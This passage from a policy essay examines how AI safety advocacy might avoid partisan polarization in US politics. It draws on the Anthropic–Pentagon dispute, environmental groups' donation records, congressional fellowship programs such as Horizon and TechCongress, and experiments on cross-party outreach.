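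The conflict grew when Anthropic tried to limit the military's use of its AI model, Claude. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The administration refused any restrictions and argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a tool for lawful purposes. In February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reported that the Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

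The government says it made the designation for security reasons, because Anthropic can influence how its models behave after the military has begun to rely on them. Anthropic says the government was punishing it for its views. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

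The facts of the dispute don't make AI safety a left-wing cause. A conservative who distrusts the government might object to mass surveillance, and a liberal might think elected officials should control the military's tools. But few voters will follow the details. Trump's description gave Republicans a cue that Anthropic is on the other side, and Anthropic is also the main known funder of the campaign for AI safeguards.

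Critics who are not Republicans also question Anthropic's motives. Citation Needed notes the suggestion that the company promotes policies that would benefit its business. White told NPR that the contest between the two super PAC networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). If people see AI policy as a fight between two companies, they may trust neither, but that would not necessarily divide them by party.

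Advocates could track how often politicians and broadcasters describe AI safety itself, and not only Anthropic, as left-wing. Insults aimed at one company may stop when a dispute ends. By July 2026, the government had removed export controls on some of Anthropic's models after the company added safeguards, so the two sides could still reach agreements. It would be more serious if Republicans began to reject safety tests because Anthropic supports them.

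## Hiring, fellowships and staffing: what slows or hastens a partisan split

AI safety organizations choose whom they hire and train, though they can't stop a president from calling their best-known donor left-wing. Nobody seems to have measured whether hiring and training choices affect partisan sorting. A proper test would need many similar movements that differed mainly in whom they hired, but real movements differ in many other ways. The case for politically mixed hiring therefore rests on the history of environmental groups, the memories of people who worked with them, and experiments on related questions.

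### How hiring could divide an issue

Suppose a new group that wants safety tests for AI hires three former staffers of Democratic senators, who do the job well partly because they know whom to call. When the group finishes a report, they call their former colleagues and describe it in language that worked in their old offices, such as holding corporations accountable. After two years, most of the politicians who have sponsored the group's ideas are Democrats. A Republican staffer who looks up the group sees mostly Democratic names and doesn't apply for a job there, so the group leans further Democratic as it hires, even if nobody intends it to.

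Some evidence supports the separate steps. In American experiments, people were less willing to interview job applicants from the other party, and less willing to choose a teammate from the other party even when that person was more skilled.

In a survey experiment, 436 congressional staffers were more likely to use information and recommend acting on it when it came from a think tank that shared their ideology. Interviews with 30 senior staffers, described in Issues in Science and Technology's *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, suggest that guidance from party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists matters more than expertise from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. If so, one knowledgeable person on a committee's staff may have more influence than several outside experts.

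A staffer's sources may affect what the office thinks voters want. The political scientist Leah Stokes and colleagues surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they often misjudged their constituents' opinions. Staffers who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information misjudged those opinions more. Staffers choose their own sources, so this doesn't prove that the groups misled them.

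### Whether Democratic climate advocates recruit Republicans

Page and Ruebeck (2025) came closest to testing the outreach step, in a set of online experiments reported in *Reaching Across the Aisle*. They built a network in which Democrats who believed in human-caused climate change could invite strangers to email Congress about it. The experiments had 21,000 participants in total, according to *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials.

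The first experiment tested whether Democrats wanted to recruit anyone. The researchers divided 8,937 of them into three groups and asked them to email Congress. In the first group, people could send invitations along with their email, and 47% emailed. In the second, strangers would hear about the email only after making their own decision, and 44% emailed. In the third, people heard nothing about others, and 31% emailed. The 3-point difference between the first two groups reflects the hope of influencing others during the experiment, and it is barely statistically significant.

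The researchers then asked 1,023 Democrats who had emailed Congress to make 20 choices. In each, they could either tell a particular stranger about their email or have the researchers pay a few dollars for carbon offsets. Participants knew that all the strangers accepted human-caused climate change. Some strangers would hear in time to be influenced and others too late, so the difference between the two cases shows how much participants wanted to recruit that kind of person. The share who chose to tell the stranger was higher when the stranger would hear in time, by 54 percentage points if the stranger was a Democrat and 42 if the stranger was a Republican. Party made far more difference than any other trait.

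Their preference was partly good judgment. The researchers later delivered real invitations, which made Democrats 5.8 points more likely to email Congress and Republicans only 2.1 points more likely. Participants had guessed about 6 and 3 points. Since Republicans still became more likely to write, an approach from a Democrat did not generally backfire, at least among Republicans who already accepted the science.

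A thousand invitations would produce about 58 extra emails if sent to Democrats or 21 if sent to Republicans, so inviting Republicans is better if each of their emails does more than 2.8 times as much good. Participants thought emails from either party were equally useful. But Page and Ruebeck cite research suggesting that legislators listen more to constituents from their own party, and in 2024 Republicans in Congress took the pro-environment side in 3% of the votes the League of Conservation Voters counted, compared with 93% for Democrats. Republican voters may therefore be the ones worth reaching, even though inviting them produces fewer extra emails.

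Dislike also played a part. Participants who could hide their own politics revealed them to 91% of the Democrats they might influence but only 34% of the Republicans. They thought hiding their politics would make their invitations to Republicans more than three times as effective, yet they still preferred to approach Democrats. In a separate test, 574 Democrats could obtain emails from either party without contacting anyone, and they valued emails from both parties equally. They wanted Republican support but preferred not to ask for it themselves, so an organization full of people like this could want Republican allies and still rarely contact any.

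The experiment is weaker evidence about professional staff. Participants came from social media, and 80% had at least a four-year degree. Lobbyists get paid to call people they may dislike. Climate change was also already partisan, so Democrats may hesitate less to approach Republicans about AI. Most importantly, every inviter was a Democrat, so the experiment can't show whether Republican inviters would have done better with Republicans, as the advice to hire Republicans assumes.

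Page and Ruebeck suggest either building separate liberal and conservative movements or reducing the dislike between their members. Training might reduce that dislike. Another group of researchers argues that activists become less hostile to the other party after learning to hold two-way conversations with its voters, for example by going door to door. The researchers studied partisan campaign work, but an AI safety organization could train its staff in a similar way.

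### Who worked for environmental groups

Federal law requires campaigns to disclose the names and employers of people who give them $200 or more, so anyone can check how an organization's staff donate. Tapscott (2010) did this for twelve large environmental groups in a Washington Examiner analysis, *Loads of campaign cash make Big Green a Democratic powerhouse*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Politics of Giving* (2008) examined big charities and foundations. Twelve years later, the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, examined the foundations again in *97% of Political Contributions by Employees of Top Foundations Went to Democrats*.

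| Donors | Period | Share of money to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, officers and directors of twelve environmental groups | 2008 to mid-2010 | 96% |
| Nature Conservancy staff | January 2007 to August 2008 | 93% |
| American Cancer Society staff | same | 88% |
| YMCA staff | same | 74% |
| American Red Cross staff | same | 73% |
| Staff of the 25 wealthiest foundations | same | 98% |
| Staff of 15 top foundations | 2019 to 2020 | 97% |

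Environmental groups were more Democratic than most of these charities, though charity workers in general leaned Democratic. Tapscott found only one Republican who received more than token amounts, the former Maryland congressman Wayne Gilchrest. The foundations, which fund much of the work nonprofits do, were almost entirely Democratic in both periods.

The figures describe donors, who are a small and unusually political part of any staff. The American Cancer Society's 88% came from 40 people out of more than 6,000. Tapscott also included directors, who may be rich supporters with no role in daily work. These percentages therefore probably overstate how uniform the groups were, although a group with many active Republicans would be unlikely to reach 96%.

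They also come too late to settle whether hiring helped cause the climate split, because by 2008 the parties in Congress had been far apart for years. The groups may have been almost entirely Democratic from the start, or their Republican staff may have left, or stopped giving to Republicans, as the party turned against the groups. Donation or party registration figures from the 1980s could help show which happened, but nobody seems to have published any for environmental groups.

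### A lobbyist who worked with both parties

An environmental lobbyist who worked in Washington from about 1990 to 2001 recalls choosing the field partly because it had not yet divided by party. Most environmental issues had Republicans and Democrats on both sides, and the lobbyist formed coalitions with members of both parties in Congress. The lobbyist also worked closely, in alliances that sometimes won, with the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, the National Taxpayers Union and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, whose spokesman later attacked Al Gore on Fox News.

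By 2001 these collaborations were breaking down. According to the lobbyist, many of the people involved had come to see them as a risk to their reputation, fundraising and access to politicians. George W. Bush dropped his commitment to regulate carbon dioxide soon after winning the presidency. Conservative activists such as Grover Norquist were also pressing for conformity through efforts like the K Street Project, in which Republicans pushed lobbying firms to hire from their party.

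This is one person's memory, and someone who spent a decade building coalitions may overestimate how common they were. It is still evidence against the idea that environmentalists talked only to Democrats. It also suggests a limit to what hiring can do, since a group can keep a conservative on staff and still lose access to that person's contacts. The lobbyist had the contacts that advocates of mixed hiring want, but lost them once donors and leaders on both sides disapproved of using them.

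Heninger, whose history of the split faults advocates for courting only one party, advises movements to recruit or persuade legislators' staff in both parties and analysts at both conservative and liberal think tanks. He thinks personal relationships often matter more than whether someone's ideology fits the cause. He also warns against giving up on either party once an issue starts to become partisan.

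Climate funders were late to support conservative groups. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes an advocate who said that interest in funding these groups was already growing before the election that gave Republicans control of Congress and the White House, but that the need still far exceeded the money. By then the groups had to change the Republican Party's settled position, whereas AI organizations can still reach people who have not yet taken a position.

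### AI fellows in both parties' offices

AI policy recruits experts through technical fellowships, which climate policy in the 1990s seems to have used much less. A nonprofit pays an expert to work in a congressional office or agency for about a year. Few congressional offices can afford to hire a computer scientist, so offices in both parties have a reason to accept fellows.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in fellowships of up to two years. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). TechCongress has sent 130 technologists to Congress since 2016 and lists all its 2026 placements in *Where They're Serving*.

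| Program | Republican offices | Democratic offices | No party stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, congressional placements in the Washington Examiner's count | 9 | 6 | none |
| TechCongress, 2026 fellows | 6 | 8 | 1 |

Both programs are close to balanced. TechCongress promises to place equal numbers of fellows with each party, and its small Democratic lean in 2026 could easily come from which fellows and offices happened to suit each other.

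A fellow's first placement probably has lasting effects. Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows moved into full-time policy or government jobs (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal*, 2026). Congressional staff tend to build careers within one party, so a fellow who starts with a Republican senator may still have useful Republican contacts ten years later.

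Partisan balance will be harder to keep from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and Republicans lose many committee jobs. A program that places people mainly with the majority would shift toward Democrats. Minority offices can't pass much, but their staff write the policy positions the party will hold when it returns to power, so AI risk advocates have good reason to keep placing people there.

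The two parties can also learn different things even when they have the same number of fellows. In TechCongress's 2026 class, fellows in Republican offices worked mainly on export controls, semiconductors, national security and energy, while those in Democratic offices worked more on privacy, consumer protection, antitrust and the future of work. Offices choose these subjects, and fellows need to work on them to be useful. But parties often begin to polarize on a new issue by defining the problem differently, and balanced placements can make each party better informed about its own version.

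While Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was hosting a Horizon fellow, his office and that of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, jointly wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. Banks later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks may have wanted a fellow because he already cared about chips, so the example can't show that the fellowship changed his views.

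### The dispute over who pays the fellows

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune (2023), critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies sooner. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to leading AI companies.

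Fortune called this influence covert, although Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first 15 people in its technology policy fellowship. But few people in Washington had read that announcement, and disclosure on a funder's website does little for a senator's colleagues who don't know that someone outside the senator's office pays the adviser in the meeting.

The criticism came from several political directions. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, repeated Politico's findings and described the funder as left-wing. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies their funder had a stake in. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and lets the host office direct each fellow's work. Some fellows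 have published essays against the most apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Horizon's reply is reasonable, but it addresses a different complaint. A program can select fellows fairly and still attract mostly people who share its funder's concerns, because they are the ones who hear about it. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had placed more fellows with Republicans than with Democrats, but conservative outlets still treated it as suspect. Its reputation depended at least as much on who funded it as on where it placed fellows.

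TechCongress has stricter rules. According to its *About Us* page, it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, and no funder may provide more than 25% of its budget. Horizon would struggle to copy this. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's foundations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. For a gift of that size to make up only a quarter of its budget, Horizon would need $35.4 million from other donors, and few large donors are interested in AI risk. It could accept a smaller program, or look for conservative donors before it needs them as a defense.

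### Teaching conservatives who are already there

Heninger's phrase "recruit or persuade" covers two methods. Horizon and TechCongress bring technical people into politics. The Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, teaches AI policy to people who already have conservative careers. Its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* takes about 20 people, who keep their jobs while they attend eight weeks of evening and lunchtime sessions, go on a weekend retreat and write a short policy memo.

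The program lists 38 fellows and alumni. Nine of them worked in the offices of Republican members of Congress, including Josh Hawley, Eric Schmitt and Cynthia Lummis. Three were at the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, and three at the Heritage Foundation. These people already knew Republican politics, so if one of them tells a senator that a model needs testing, the advice comes from a trusted colleague rather than a visiting expert paid by a foundation.

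The method also costs less than one full-time salary. Stipends of up to $1,500 for 20 people come to at most $30,000, and the other expenses are meals, the retreat and staff time. A legislative assistant who spends three hours a week on AI for eight weeks will learn enough to ask better questions, but probably not enough to judge a company's safety report.

The think tank has since renamed the program the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, presumably to match Trump's order renaming AI. An insider would notice that the new name makes the course easier to attend for a Republican staffer whose boss supports Trump, though an outsider might mock the change.

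The content also follows conservative interests, with listed topics including national security, energy, competition with China, the labor market, and children and the family. None of these topics is specifically about humans losing control of AI, although speakers may raise it. Advocates who fund programs like this can't assume that graduates will share their main worry, because the programs may produce Republicans who understand AI well and conclude that the country should build it faster.

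AI safety organizations have begun to help with this kind of recruiting. The think tank runs a research stream within MATS, a program that trains people for AI safety work. One of the stream's suggested projects, described in MATS's *FAI AI Team*, is to develop and place conservative and center-right AI talent.

Advertising in more places is simpler still. TechCongress's fellowship appeared in May 2026 on the website of America's Future (2026), a network for young conservatives and libertarians. Groups with an office in Washington, D.C., should be careful about choosing staff by party, because the city's law bars most employers from discriminating by political affiliation. They can recruit in new places and value experience with Republican offices, but they can't reserve a job for a Republican.

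### Staff who speak about other causes

Hiring also affects mission creep. In an office where nearly everyone votes the same way, a statement about abortion or policing may seem harmless because no colleague objects. A few conservative employees could warn the organization about how outsiders will interpret such a statement.

The Sierra Club went ahead with its shift toward social justice despite such a warning from its members. Why Evolution Is True's *Social justice wrecks the Sierra Club* (2025) quotes a New York Times report on a survey of them. Members supported racial justice, but they ranked climate change first among their priorities and racism tied for last. More than half worried that the shift would distract from protecting the environment and alienate conservatives. According to Deseret News (2025), one hunter from Wisconsin wrote that he felt chased away because of his views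 on social issues.

The Sierra Club has lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019 and has held three rounds of layoffs since 2022, according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*. The club says the Times's account "couldn't be more wrong." It also faced allegations of sexual misconduct during this period, so its new social justice causes may explain only part of the loss. All of this happened long after climate change became partisan, so it shows only that taking on new causes can weaken an organization.

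Some charity leaders limit their own political activity. Charles MacCormack, then head of Save the Children, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2008 that he would never put a political sign on his lawn or a bumper sticker on his car. Steve Taylor of the United Way had worked for the Republican senator Chuck Hagel, but gave to no candidates because he found he was more effective when he set his own views aside. Others, such as Sheffield Hale, the American Cancer Society's chief lawyer, refused such limits. "I didn't give up my civil rights" by taking the job, said Hale, who donated to candidates he knew in both parties.

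For AI safety groups, a sensible rule would cover only the few people who speak for the organization. Politicians and reporters rarely know what a junior researcher thinks about housing. A wider rule would do more harm because it would drive away people who care about politics, and AI policy needs many of them. Silence also can't hide a one-sided staff for long, because a hostile journalist could use federal records to repeat Tapscott's analysis on AI safety organizations in an afternoon.

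### Endorsements

Endorsing candidates is more visible than anything staff post online, and opponents remember it. In 2004 the Republican staff of a Senate committee under Jim Inhofe wrote *Political Activity of Environmental Groups and Their Supporting Foundations*, a report with a section headed "Questionably non-partisan". Its evidence included a conservation group's endorsement of John Kerry, that year's Democratic presidential nominee.

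In 2008, Defenders of Wildlife spent more than $637,000 against John McCain and the Sierra Club spent about $455,000, despite his two climate bills with Lieberman. They had reason to, since his voting record had worsened and Obama's promises were stronger. But a Republican senator deciding whether to take a risk on climate policy could see that McCain's bills had not earned him even the groups' neutrality.

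The Environmental Defense Fund tried to stay on good terms with some Republicans. It had a history of not endorsing candidates, but in 2020 its political arm worked to defeat Trump while still helping a few Republicans (Aton, Cama and Sobczyk 2020, *Inside the rise of the green super PACs*). In 2024 it spent more than $140,000 to help Dan Newhouse, a Republican congressman from Washington state, against a Trump-backed challenger from his own party (Cama 2024, *Greens aid Republican in fight against Trump-backed rival*). Environmental groups spent most of their money that year on Democrats, so support like this is unlikely to change how Republicans in general see them.

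Charities can't legally endorse candidates, so the campaign groups connected with them decide whom to support. On AI, Public First supports candidates in both parties through separate committees. Research institutes and fellowship programs would be wise to keep their names, staff and offices separate from such committees. A Republican office may not want a fellow from an organization whose affiliate is paying for ads against its member.

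### What mixed hiring can cost

A single Republican in an otherwise Democratic office may be there mainly for show. Such a hire changes little if colleagues still set the agenda, and may come to feel used. Other Republicans may dismiss the gesture. Clarke and Byrnes (2026) studied a similar suspicion about politicians in an experiment with 2,326 elected officials and politically engaged Americans. Belonging to the Problem Solvers Caucus, a group of House members from both parties, could change how people judged a lawmaker's ideology, though not equally for every lawmaker. So even committed partisans don't always treat a bipartisan label as empty talk. But the caucus's members are in fact more centrist and more bipartisan than other House members. An advocacy group that hires one Republican to make introductions has less evidence to support its label. It would have more if that person controlled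 a budget or could veto a public statement.

Mixed offices may also become less frank. Staff who want to keep the peace may stop criticizing a bad bill if one party wrote it, or play down a danger that Republican contacts find embarrassing. This would be a serious loss in a field whose main service to government is accurate warnings. Separate liberal and conservative groups, as Leicht and Page and Ruebeck suggest in different ways, avoid some of the problem because nobody has to agree with colleagues from the other side. But they also have fewer people who will point out a partisan mistake.

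Programs that serve both parties may select agreeable people over expert ones. TechCongress looks for fellows who want to contribute broadly and avoids those with narrow interests or policy agendas. This helps offices trust its fellows, but it could also exclude a scientist who has spent ten years on one danger and has strong opinions about it. That scientist may be the person Congress should hear from, and could testify at a hearing instead, where strong opinions are expected.

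Employers can sometimes hire for both political contacts and expertise. Miller, McCrain and colleagues (2024), in *Partisanship, Expertise, or Connections*, asked interest groups to choose between invented candidates for lobbying jobs. The groups wanted both policy knowledge and connections to decision-makers, with little evidence that they valued connections more. AI safety groups may find it harder to find both in one person, because few people yet have deep knowledge of advanced AI and years of experience in Republican politics. For now, pairing a technical expert with a former Republican staffer may work better than waiting for someone who is both.
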